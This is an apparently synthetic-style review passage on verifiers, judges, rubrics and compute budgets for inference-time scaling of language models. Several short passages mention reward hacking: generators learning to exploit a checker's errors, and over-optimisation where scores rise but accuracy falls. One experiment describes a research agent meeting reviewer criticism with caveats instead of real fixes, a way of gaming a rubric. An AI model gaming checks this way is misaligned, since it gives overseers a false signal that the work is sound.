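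For the difficulty test, the developer should use one batch of candidates to identify the hard problems and another to test the verifier. Otherwise some problems will count as hard only because the sampled candidates happened to be poor. For the generator test, leaving out a whole family of models is safer, because versions of the same model tend to produce similar outputs. On open-ended tasks, agreement between two independent experts shows how closely a verifier could reasonably match an expert's judgments.

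### New subjects

*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, to test verifiers trained to score the steps of mathematical solutions. The test covered about 150 questions per subject, and Llama-3.1-8B wrote the solutions. The system chose each answer by a vote among 16 solutions, weighting each solution by its lowest step score. The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary majority vote and the percentage points each verifier added.

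| Subject | Majority vote | Math-Shepherd | Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | +1.7 | +4.8 | +6.5 |
| Physics | 58.5% | +3.3 | +2.9 | +6.3 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | +1.5 | +2.0 | +7.5 |
| Biology | 75.4% | 0.0 | +0.3 | +4.6 |
| Law | 35.9% | +1.3 | +0.4 | +7.9 |
| History | 49.2% | +0.7 | +0.2 | +1.5 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | −0.1 | +0.3 | +4.3 |

Math-Shepherd and Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM were trained only on mathematics. They helped in physics and chemistry, where solutions involve calculation, but in history and philosophy they added at most one correct answer.

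Zeng and colleagues trained a verifier called VersaPRM to fix this. They took 5,750 other questions from the same 14 subjects and had Llama-3.1-8B write 16 solutions to each. Llama-3.1-70B, given the correct answer, then looked for the first bad step in each solution. When the researchers checked 90 solutions by hand, they agreed with 83% of the "no bad step" labels and 70% of the others, which suggests that about a quarter of the 84,098 labels are wrong. When the labelling prompt left out the correct answer and the definitions of good and bad steps, agreement on the "no bad step" group fell from 83% to 7%.

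VersaPRM's gains are large, but they don't show that it can handle a new subject, because it was trained on all 14 subjects. A more informative comparison is between two smaller versions, one trained only on the mathematics questions from the new data and the other on an equally large random sample from all subjects. The mixed version was better outside mathematics and slightly better within it. Both were trained on the same question format, so the variety of subjects probably explains the difference.

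*ContextPRM* (2025) comes closer to a held-out test. Its verifier judges whether each step follows from the one before, on the theory that this skill depends less on the subject than factual knowledge does. The verifier was trained on VersaPRM's training solutions, relabelled by GPT-4o mini, which found a bad step in 25% of the solutions originally labelled sound. Across nine subjects far from mathematics, weighted voting with this verifier beat majority voting by 6.5%, compared with 2.2% for VersaPRM. A version trained on a single non-mathematical subject also beat VersaPRM, even though most of the test subjects were new to it.

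The new labels or the new training format alone improved on VersaPRM by only about 0.5% in these subjects, so the gain needed both. The full method did 2.2% worse than VersaPRM in mathematics, possibly because the verifier is given only the question, the current step and the previous step during training. In the p² − 1 proof, step 4 combines divisibility by 8 from step 2 with divisibility by 3 from step 3, so a verifier without step 2 can't check where the 8 came from.

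Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, asked whether a general verifier should score steps at all. They compared outcome and process verifiers, each in a version that gives only a score and a version that first writes out a check. In mathematics, as in earlier work, the process verifier did better than the outcome verifier when both gave only a score, and writing out a check helped both kinds.

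Across the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, however, the two score-only designs did about equally well. Of the two that wrote out a check, the process verifier was not competitive, while the outcome verifier was the most reliable design and improved accuracy in every subject. Its advantage held on GPQA Diamond and on medical and legal exams. MMLU-Pro already includes health and law, so the medical and legal exams test new questions more than new subjects.

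The way the researchers chose training examples partly explains this. They had a language model write checks and kept those whose verdicts matched the labels. An outcome check needs one matching verdict, but a process check needs a match on every step up to the first error. Outside mathematics, the step labels came from a language model and were often wrong, so filtering left 94,156 process checks compared with 171,780 outcome checks. The remaining process checks also underrepresented long solutions, which have more chances for a mismatch.

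### Harder problems

A second difficulty for process verifiers is that harder problems tend to need longer solutions. Lee and colleagues show, in theory and in their data, that when the verdict depends on every step, the risk of misjudging a solution rises with its length. A process verifier that stops at the first error also rejects solutions in which the model makes a mistake and later corrects it, even when the final answer is right.

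Some verifiers carry over to harder problems. A generative verifier trained on GSM8K's school problems improved answer selection on MATH, and RL^V, trained on MATH, helped on problems that combine two skills from MATH. But the 72-billion-parameter Qwen verifier scored much lower on Hard2Verify than on ProcessBench, which suggests that verifiers carry over less well to olympiad-level problems.

Success can drop on harder problems even if the verifier's error rates stay the same, because its precision falls when fewer candidates are correct. Tests of generalisation to harder problems should therefore compare true and false positive rates across difficulty levels, as well as the share of problems solved. If both error rates hold steady, the verifier has generalised, but it may still not be accurate enough for the harder problems.

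### New generators

A reward model may need only a new acceptance threshold when the generator changes, as Iyengar found with 19 reward models and answers from two Llama models.

A reward model tends to give all of a stronger generator's answers higher scores, whether right or wrong. Suppose the old generator's correct answers average 0.7 and its wrong ones 0.4, with both sets of scores normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. A threshold of 0.57 accepts 90% of the correct answers and 4% of the wrong ones. If the stronger generator's scores are all 0.1 higher, the same threshold accepts 24% of its wrong answers. Raising the threshold to 0.67 restores the old error rates.

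To reset the passing score, the developer collects a sample of correct answers from the new generator and picks the score that 90% of them exceed. With a sample of 50, the share of all the generator's correct answers that will pass is uncertain by about 4 percentage points. Best-of-N doesn't need this adjustment, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

A new mark can't help if the new generator's wrong answers now score closer to its correct ones. Iyengar's comparison also covers only two related models on one benchmark. The developer should therefore measure both error rates again after resetting the mark.

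The labelled pilot also needs to represent the new generator. In another of Iyengar's experiments, when small pilots consisted of the oldest of 175 SWE-bench systems, every forecasting method underestimated how many issues the later systems would solve.

Several verifiers have worked with generators they were not trained on. VersaPRM was trained on solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but improved voting among solutions by the 70-billion-parameter version. The gain was small with DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, which Zeng and colleagues tested only on law questions. RL^V also transferred to other generators, as did many of the Python checks that Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had language models write.

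### Comparing an answer with a reference

Some verifiers described as general solve the easier problem of deciding whether an answer matches a known correct one. General-Reasoner, a 2025 project to train reasoning models in many subjects, replaced unreliable text comparison with a small language model that reads the question, the reference answer and the new answer. CompassVerifier, also from 2025, does the same for mathematics, factual knowledge and other reasoning tasks, and can mark a response as right, wrong or invalid.

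These checkers extend reinforcement learning to subjects such as chemistry and economics, where fixed rules often fail to recognise a correct answer. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers*, list three drawbacks: the checker has to be a strong model, the generator can learn to exploit the checker's mistakes, and the checker takes up memory throughout training. Their method, VeriFree, uses no checker and trains the model to give the reference answer a higher probability. It matched or beat training with a model-based checker on MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SuperGPQA and several mathematics benchmarks.

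All these methods need a reference answer, which limits their use for selection at inference. A new question has no reference answer, and if it had one, the system could submit it without having to select among candidates. If another model supplies the reference, the check compares two guesses.

A reference-based checker can still help with majority voting by recognising equivalent answers. Suppose ten candidates give "1/2" three times, "0.5" three times and "2" four times. A vote on the exact text picks "2", but merging equivalent answers first makes one half win by six votes to four. A developer can also use the checker to label pilot data, after measuring how often it is wrong.

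### Criteria in place of a reference

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) introduced DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model that needs no reference answer. Given a request and one or more responses, the model first writes principles for judging them, such as accuracy or clarity. It then criticises and scores each response according to those principles. During training, it earns a reward when its scores agree with known preferences among responses. For a more reliable result, the system repeats the process with new principles and adds up the scores. A second model can filter out poor evaluations before the scores are added.

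Writing new principles for each request lets one model judge code, essays and advice. But the same model writes and applies the principles, so it may omit a requirement that it can't interpret correctly. Running several evaluations and adding their scores helps only partly. If a crucial principle appears in 30% of evaluations, there is a 94% chance that at least one of eight independent evaluations will include it, but on average it will affect only 30% of the scores being added.

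The developers tested DeepSeek-GRM on public benchmarks for reward models, including RewardBench, where a high rank is weak evidence of good selection.

With a rubric, the criteria are fixed before the judge sees any response. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues use a separate list of weighted criteria for each question to train models in medicine and science. A judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the score is

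Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise. Alternatively, the judge can read the whole list and give one overall score.

Adding up scores across criteria can hide a serious error. Suppose a verifier grades a message to a traveller on four criteria: the correct price (weight 5), the departure time (3), the baggage rules (3) and a polite tone (1). A message that gets only the price wrong scores 7/12. A polite message with the right price but no departure time or baggage rules scores 6/12, so the system would send the one with the wrong price. FrontierCode avoids this by giving a score of zero when any essential requirement is missed, but someone has to identify the essential requirements in advance.

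A rubric written from a reference answer has the same limitation at inference as a reference-based checker. For a new question, a person or a model has to write the criteria from the question alone. The developer can test the rubric by having experts rank several responses without seeing it, then checking whether its scores give the same order. If they don't, the rubric may be missing something, or the judge may be applying it badly. To find out which, the developer can have an expert score the same responses with the rubric.

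### A new judge for each generator

Meta's *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model* presents RLLM, a 2026 method for training models on tasks with and without right answers. It works as follows:

1. The model to be trained writes answers to a varied set of tasks, and the researchers give each answer a reference score, called the teacher score.
2. A second language model, the judge, reasons about each answer and predicts its score. It earns a reward of 1 if the two scores match and 0 if they don't.
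3. The trained judge then supplies the rewards for training the original model.

The judge can work with or without a reference answer and score responses one at a time, in pairs or in larger groups. Meta treats rubrics as a special case, because the judge can apply suitable criteria in its reasoning without a written list.

A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters improved by 12% on AIME 2024 after training with a 32-billion-parameter judge and no reference answers. On instructions without a right answer, RLLM matched or beat training with a conventional reward model. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 picked the better response in those comparisons, so the results don't show whether people would prefer RLLM's responses.

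The judge had to be much stronger than the generator. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter judge on its own answers did not improve it, while the same method raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter judge by 10 percentage points.

Meta trained two more judges of the larger size, one on answers from a weaker Llama model and one on answers from Qwen3-8B. Each became more accurate on held-out answers from the model whose answers it had trained on, but neither helped the 1.7-billion-parameter model improve. RLLM therefore needs a new judge for each generator, even though it uses one training recipe for many tasks.

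Meta's result seems to conflict with VersaPRM's transfer. One difference is that Meta used its judges to train a generator, which could then learn to produce whatever the judges wrongly reward, whereas VersaPRM only chose among finished answers. Meta's result shows that a judge's accuracy on one generator's answers is poor evidence of its accuracy on another's, but it doesn't show that Meta's judges would fail at selection.

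### A "universal verifier" for images

In *Generative Universal Verifier as Multimodal Meta-Reasoner*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a verifier "universal" when it covers many kinds of visual check. Their benchmark, ViVerBench, has 3,594 questions in 16 categories, such as whether a picture matches its description or whether a path through a maze is valid. The correct verdict is "true" for half the questions and "false" for the rest, so guessing scores 0.5. People scored 0.932, while the best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.745.

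OmniVerifier is a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on about 28,000 examples. Wrong examples were made automatically by changing either a detail in an image's description or an object in the image itself.

| Task | Before training | OmniVerifier | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects match the description | 0.531 | 0.728 | 0.938 |
| Spatial relations | 0.504 | 0.742 | 0.988 |
| Image matches LaTeX code | 0.742 | 0.912 | 0.706 |
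| Image matches chart code | 0.556 | 0.548 | 0.928 |
| Physics in a still image | 0.529 | 0.517 | 0.929 |
| Maze | 0.527 | 0.563 | 0.997 |
| All 16 tasks | 0.570 | 0.653 | 0.932 |

The gains are large where the verifier compares an image with a text, but in mazes, charts and physics it remained close to guessing.

A separate experiment tested transfer more directly by training four verifiers, each on one type of data. Training on objects alone also helped with attributes, LaTeX and spatial relations. Training on spatial relations helped with objects, attributes and counting. Training on mazes helped with almost nothing else. Zhang and colleagues conclude that one data set can cover matching and simple relations, but that tasks such as mazes and robotics need their own data. The term "universal" therefore overstates OmniVerifier's coverage, even for image tasks.

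The verifier can also write an instruction for correcting an image, such as changing "2018" on a sign to "2008". The generator edits the image, and the cycle repeats up to ten times or until the verifier approves. Zhang and colleagues compared this with choosing the best of ten separate images, using a generator called Qwen-Image:

| Method | T2I-ReasonBench | GenEval++ |
|---|---|---|
| One image | 55.5 | 0.675 |
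| Best of ten, OmniVerifier | 58.1 | 0.693 |
| Repeated editing, untrained Qwen verifier | 57.4 | 0.682 |
| Repeated editing, OmniVerifier | 59.2 | 0.718 |

Repeated editing did better than selection and took about 47% as long. The untrained verifier provided about half of the editing gain on T2I-ReasonBench, which tests images that require reasoning, but only a sixth on GenEval++, which tests complex arrangements of objects. Editing suits images because a fault often affects a small area, so the generator can keep the rest.

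### Whether open-ended work can be verified

Researchers disagree about how far these methods can go when the task has no right answer. Meta argues for RLLM on the grounds that a strong judge can reason about any response, including one that no fixed rule could score. Researchers working on rubrics similarly hope that experts or models can break good work down into criteria that a judge can apply. If they are right, better judges should gradually extend selection and training to open-ended tasks.

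*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), an essay about AI's effects on society, describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. If developers train and select mainly on tasks they can check, models should improve fastest on those tasks.

Their main evidence is an experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. The researchers gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished human-written papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and further credit for experiments. It did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors rejected both of its papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. When the researchers repeated one task with GPT-5.6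 Sol and different agent software, they found most of the same problems.

The agent also sent its drafts to AI reviewers, both a second agent and outside reviewing tools. Its own AI review never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and the AI reviews raised many of the faults that the human authors later found. When a review criticised the design of an experiment, the agent usually added a caveat instead of changing the design. This gives the optimists some support, since the generator failed to use checks that worked.

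However, rejecting two bad papers is weak evidence of good judgement, because a reviewer that rejects everything would have done the same. A fairer test would also give the AI reviewers the human authors' papers, without saying who wrote each one.

The agent's caveats also show a risk with rubrics. A sensible rubric for research might reward a paper for acknowledging its limitations, and the agent could meet that criterion by adding caveats without improving the research. Criteria work best when they are hard to meet without doing the task well, such as requiring a message to a traveller to include the correct price.

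Expert verdicts on research are unreliable too. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. These figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have agreed with either committee about as often as the committees agreed with each other. The developer of an AI reviewer should report its true and false positive rates separately, because raw agreement with human decisions is not a useful measure here.

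The experiment is better evidence that a gap exists than that it is growing. It covers two research questions at one point in time, and measuring growth would require repeating it with later models. Stronger models have since appeared, and Kirgis and colleagues plan further runs. The three people who wrote the essay also worked on the experiment, so the essay and the experiment are not independent. The human reviewers knew that an agent had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but the scores were so low that this probably didn't determine the outcome.

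For inference-time scaling, the most direct test would be to have an agent write several papers on the same question, let an AI judge choose one, and ask experts to rank them without knowing the judge's choice. If the experts consistently preferred the chosen paper to a random one, the judge would be useful for selection even without a right answer to check against. But if every paper were as weak as these two, even a perfect judge could not find one worth submitting.

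## Dividing a budget between answers and checks

A developer with a fixed budget must make five choices in this order: whether to sample more than once, which model to sample from, how many candidates to draw, how much of the budget to use on checking each one, and how strict to make the verifier. The choices affect one another, so a rule that works well on one benchmark can do badly on another.

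### Whether to sample more than once

Repeated sampling is worth considering only if the ceiling is well above single-attempt accuracy and the system can discard failed attempts. The second condition rules out many agent tasks. An agent that tries five ways of booking a flight may end up with five bookings. Coding agents avoid this by working on a copy of the code, but a company can't easily copy its live email or cloud accounts.

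Li, Inan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica*, add that parallel runs in a shared workspace can interfere with one another. They simulate each action instead. A model looks up what it needs in the real system through read-only requests, then predicts what the action would return without carrying it out. Many runs can then explore the same workspace, although a selected run is only as trustworthy as the simulation.

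A simpler option is to sample plans and carry out only one. Yang and colleagues tried this on 160 tasks that involve operating apps. Average success across five models fell by 4.2 percentage points with two plans per task and by 4.6 with four. These averages are poor evidence about planning itself, because some models rarely started acting. With two plans, MiniMax M2.5 failed at the planning or selection stage on 159 of the 160 tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which handled the format better, went from 78 successes to 82 with two plans and 81 with four.

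The developer can also postpone the step that can't be undone. For example, an agent can draft ten versions of an email, use a verifier to choose one, and send only that one.

Even when runs are easy to discard, the gains may be small. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports that general-purpose agents improved with a modest number of extra turns, after which their results often fluctuated or got worse. Parallel runs made it more likely that at least one run was correct, but the agents often failed to identify it.

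### Which model to sample from

One attempt by a better model may cost less than several by a weaker one. Yang and colleagues' benchmark, SELF-POT (October 2026), compares the two in dollars, counting the cost of every call, including the judge's. It has 350 tasks: 60 mathematics tasks, 100 programming tasks, 160 app tasks and 30 tasks in a command-line terminal. Five low-cost models could sample several answers or revise their answers, while Claude Opus 5.5 answered each task once.

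| Task | Model and method | Solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one attempt | 46 of 60 | $0.051 |
| Mathematics | Flash, vote among three | 50 of 60 | $0.144 |
| Mathematics | Flash, judge chooses among three | 52 of 60 | $0.176 |
| Mathematics | Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 57 of 60 | $0.103 |
| Programming | GLM-5, one attempt | 66 of 100 | $0.103 |
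| Programming | GLM-5, best of three on the printed examples | 87 of 100 | $0.306 |
| Programming | Flash, one attempt | 99 of 100 | $0.013 |
| Programming | Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 93 of 100 | $0.028 |

Sampling helped GLM-5 a great deal in programming, but a single attempt by Flash solved more problems for less than a twentieth of the price. In mathematics, Opus was cheaper and more accurate than three attempts by Flash. At Flash's off-peak price, about half the price in the table, voting would cost $0.072 and judging $0.088. Both would be cheaper than Opus but still less accurate. Small details of the set-up also affected the results, as a missing software library caused six of Opus's seven programming failures. With the library installed, Opus solved 99 problems.

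Mixing two models helps less than their separate success rates suggest, because models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar found that the solve rates of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B on MATH problems had a correlation of 0.80. Mixing them added 1.6 points, whereas it would have added about 5 if their failures had been independent.

### How many answers and how many checks

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared majority voting with a generative verifier at equal computation. Earlier comparisons counted only the solutions, so a verifier that matched voting with a quarter as many solutions looked more efficient. With S solutions and V checks of each one, the cost is

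C = S(1 + λV)

where λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. For the fine-tuned Llama verifier λ was 2, so a solution with 32 checks cost as much as 65 unchecked solutions.

| Model that solves and verifies | Benchmark | Compute needed to match voting's best | Largest gain over voting | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned to verify | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
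| Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned to verify | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

Voting was therefore the better choice at low budgets. For the small Llama model, voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, and verification was worth using only beyond that point. Some gains are tiny in absolute terms, since 2.5% of AIME's 30 problems is less than one problem. Hard problems benefited more from verification. On AIME 2024, the small Llama verifier scored nearly twice as high as voting, using 256 times the computation.

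To divide a larger budget, Singhi and colleagues fitted power laws to the best number of solutions and the best number of checks per solution. On MATH they found:

| Model | Solutions grow as | Checks per solution grow as |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | C^0.57 | C^0.39 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | C^0.75 | C^0.32 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | C^0.69 | C^0.43 |

For the small Llama model, a budget 100 times larger calls for about 14 times as many solutions and 6 times as many checks of each. The exponents should not be extrapolated far beyond the tested range. For the other two models, the exponents add up to more than 1, and since compute grows roughly as S × V when there are many checks, following both would eventually exceed the budget. It is safer to set the number of solutions and calculate the number of checks per solution from the compute formula.

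The results also assume that the verifier is as large as the generator. A small reward model uses far less computation per check, which makes λ close to zero. Better checks also change the balance. The fine-tuned verifier needed up to 16 times less computation than an untrained one to reach the same accuracy.

SELF-POT supports starting with a selection rule that needs no model calls. On 292 sets of three mathematics answers, selecting with a judge gave 186 correct submissions and voting gave 182, a difference that could be due to chance, but voting cost 12–21% less. In programming, selecting with the printed examples gave 453 correct submissions, compared with 376 for the judge, and cost 12–49% less.

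A compromise is to use the judge only when candidates tie on the examples. This rule gave 452 correct submissions, but it still used the judge in 465 of 498 sets because ties were so common. The judge could make little difference, since in 426 of those ties every tied program was correct. The third candidate also made little difference, as choosing between the first two gave 448 correct submissions.

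### Predicting each option from a pilot

Iyengar's planner, SPLIT (October 2026), replaces rules of thumb with a calculation from a labelled pilot:

1. Run the pilot, with about 32 candidates per problem.
2. Estimate how the solve rate and the verifier's error rates vary between problems, how often different models fail on the same problems, and how often repeated verifier calls repeat a mistake.
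3. List the configurations that the budget allows. Each one specifies a model or a mix of two, a number of candidates, and either a number of verifier calls or a pass mark.
4. Predict each configuration's success with the formula for accept-or-reject selection, averaged over problems, and choose the highest.

Suppose a generator solves a problem 30% of the time, and a judge accepts 80% of correct candidates and 30% of wrong ones. Suppose also that generating a candidate and calling the judge each use one unit of the budget, that judge calls are independent, and that the majority verdict decides.

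| Calls per candidate | Budget 16: candidates | Success | Budget 64: candidates | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 53% | 32 | 53% |
| 3 | 4 | 57% | 16 | 64% |
| 5 | 2 | 45% | 10 | 71% |
| 9 | 1 | 29% | 6 | 76% |

The best number of calls is three with the small budget and nine with the large one. Real judges repeat their mistakes, so extra calls help less than independent ones would. In Iyengar's tests on GPQA, planning as if the calls were independent lowered accuracy by half a point.

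Iyengar calibrated SPLIT on half the problems in each data set and tested its choices on the other half. The measure was regret, the gap in percentage points between the chosen configuration and the best one in hindsight. SPLIT's regret ranged from 0.02 on GPQA to 0.8 on CodeContests. Every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points somewhere:

| Rule | Smallest regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the strongest model | 0.9 (CodeContests) | 12.4 (MATH) |
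| Use the most accurate model for its cost | 3.7 (CodeContests) | 19.8 (MATH) |
| Mix all models equally | 2.3 (CodeContests) | 16.7 (MATH) |
| Follow Singhi and colleagues' exponents | 0.05 (MATH-500) | 12.0 (MATH) |
| One judge call per candidate | 0.1 (MATH-500) | 2.6 (GPQA) |
| Nine judge calls per candidate | 1.7 (MATH-500) | 3.8 (GPQA) |
| Pass mark of 0.5 | – | 2.6 (SWE-bench Verified) |
| No verifier | – | 3.6 (SWE-bench Verified) |

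The nine-call rule did badly on GPQA because it left too little money for candidates, even though extra calls improve precision there. The losses of about 12 points on MATH occurred because, at the smallest budgets, the rules picked a 70-billion-parameter model that the budget couldn't pay for even once, so they submitted nothing. SPLIT instead drew three answers from an 8-billion-parameter model and solved 36% of the problems. Any developer would notice that the larger model was over budget, and Singhi and colleagues' exponents don't cover the choice of model.

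SPLIT can choose well even when its forecasts are poor, because it only has to rank the options. On MATH, its worst forecast was wrong by 11 points on average, but its regret was 0.54. Most of the error was the same for every option and so didn't affect the ranking.

The range of 0.02 to 0.8 makes the method look slightly better than it is, because it uses the version of SPLIT that suited each data set. Regret also leaves out the work of running the pilot. With 250 problems and 32 candidates for each, a pilot needs 8,000 labelled candidates, so it is worthwhile only for a system that will answer many more questions than that.

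### How strict to be

The right pass mark depends on the number of attempts. Iyengar found that, with one run per issue on SWE-bench Verified, a pass mark of 0.5 lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, which means the verifier rejected about 23% of the correct patches.

A simplified case shows how this changes with more runs. Suppose an agent fixes an issue 30% of the time. A lenient mark accepts 95% of correct patches and 60% of wrong ones, while a strict mark accepts 77% of correct patches and 30% of wrong ones.

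| Runs | No verifier | Lenient mark | Strict mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 29% | 23% |
| 2 | 30% | 37% | 36% |
| 4 | 30% | 40% | 47% |
| 16 | 30% | 40% | 52% |

With one run, rejecting a correct patch is always a loss. If the system has four runs and rejects a good patch, another is likely to pass, so the strict mark works better because of its higher precision. SPLIT followed the same pattern on the real data, using no verifier for one run, a lenient mark for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

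The verifier was more lenient on easy issues, so a version of SPLIT that assumed the same error rates for every issue chose too strict a pass mark at 16 runs. Its regret was 2.4 points, compared with 0.3 for the version that let the rates vary. Submitting the highest-scoring patch did better than any pass mark with two or more runs, but a pass mark is still useful when a wrong patch is worse than no patch, or when the system can save money by stopping early.

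### When to stop sampling

In Iyengar's simulation on CodeContests, stopping at the first passing candidate under accept-or-reject selection saved 5–25% of the budget with almost no loss of success. Using the saved budget on problems that still had no accepted program raised success by 0.56 points on average. The gain was small because most of these problems were too hard for any of the models.

Majority voting can stop once no other answer can catch up. If the budget allows 15 votes and one answer already has eight, the rest are unnecessary.

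Best-of-N has no such stopping point, because a later candidate might always score higher. The usual solution is to weigh the expected improvement against the compute needed for another candidate. If the next candidate has a 5% chance of beating the current best score, and would beat it by 0.2 on average when it does, the expected gain is 0.01. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) estimates this gain by fitting a curve to the upper half of the scores seen so far. It stops when the best score exceeds a cautious estimate of the score at which another candidate is no longer worth the compute. *BEACON* (2025) makes the same comparison using Bayesian updating, so it stops early when the scores are similar and continues when they vary widely. Both rules measure improvement in the reward model's score, which can keep rising after accuracy has begun to fall.

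### Doing without a verifier

Two methods from 2026 are meant for questions where the developer has no good verifier. One trains the generator on practice problems, and the other uses the generator's confidence to choose an answer.

Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Self-Play*, start with one hard programming problem and train two copies of Qwen3-8B, a proposer and a solver. The proposer writes a related practice problem with a program that solves it, and running that program on test inputs supplies the expected outputs. The solver earns a reward when its own program passes all the tests. If the solver succeeds on a share r of its attempts, the proposer's reward is

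1 − 2|r − ½|

which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. For a target problem about finding large common divisors within a list, one practice problem asked for the largest number that divides at least K elements. After training, the solver attempts the target.

The method still relies on verification, but only for problems whose answers the system can compute. The tests used LiveCodeBench problems that the untrained model solved sometimes, but less than 70% of the time. With no verifier for the target, training raised the average accuracy of eight answers by 35 points, mostly in the first ten steps. The main comparison did not give ordinary sampling as much computation. However, when Yoshiyama and colleagues increased the number of samples, accuracy improved mainly when the verifier was strong.

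Voting did slightly better than training when the correct program's behaviour was the most common among the samples, but training did better when it was only the second most common. Training gained almost nothing on problems that the model solved 10% of the time or less. It also needs a program interpreter and a separate training run for every problem, so it suits a few valuable problems better than a stream of ordinary requests.

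Consilience costs much less per question. Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling*, found that the most confident answer is often a bad choice on hard problems. On those that GPT-OSS-120B solved less than 20% of the time, its wrong answers were more confident on average than its correct ones. They therefore look for reasoning that starts uncertain and ends confident. The confidence at each token is

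c = −(1/5) Σ log P(token)

summed over the five most likely tokens. It is high when nearly all the probability is on one of them. The score is

S = (average c near the end) − 3 × (average c near the start)

and the system submits the answer with the highest score. Suppose one answer's confidence rises from 8 to 10 and another's from 9 to 11. Their scores are −14 and −16, so the system chooses the first, even though the second is more confident throughout.

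With 64 samples per problem, this method raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 65.7% to 69.7%. When a coding agent used it on SWE-bench Verified, sampling 32 versions of each large edit, GPT-OSS-120B's score rose from 23.0% to 26.9% and Qwen3-Coder-Next's from 65.3% to 67.3%. The whole Qwen run took 18 hours instead of 8.

These gains are modest for so many samples, and they depend on which part of the response is scored. The 69.7% came from scoring only the reasoning. Including the final answer in the score gave 62.2%, which is worse than choosing at random. The method made almost no difference on easy problems. It needs token probabilities, as do the expected scores in LLM-as-a-Verifier, and a small labelled set to check the settings for each model.

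### A checklist for spending the budget

1. Compare the planned system with one attempt by a stronger model, at current prices.
2. Make sure the system can discard failed attempts. If it can't, sample plans or drafts and act once.
3. Try a selection rule that needs no model calls, such as voting for short answers or the given examples for code. Pay for a judge only if it does better on the same candidates.
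4. Decide what the system submits when the verifier crashes or returns no usable verdict.
5. List what the budget can buy, counting every check, and predict each option's success from the pilot.
6. Set the pass mark for the planned number of attempts. With a single attempt, submit it unless a wrong answer is worse than none.
7. Repeat the calculation when the model, the verifier or the prices change.

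Several signs show that more sampling has stopped helping:

- Doubling the number of candidates produces a correct one for hardly any new problems. The system needs a better generator.
- Coverage keeps rising but accuracy doesn't. In a pilot by Yang and colleagues on seven hard mathematics problems, voting peaked at four samples while coverage continued to grow. The system needs a better way to select.
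- Almost every problem already has an accepted candidate. With accept-or-reject selection, more samples can't improve the result.
- Over-optimisation has set in, with the winning score rising but not the accuracy. The system needs fewer candidates or another verifier.
- The next doubling costs more than one attempt by a model that solves more of the remaining problems.
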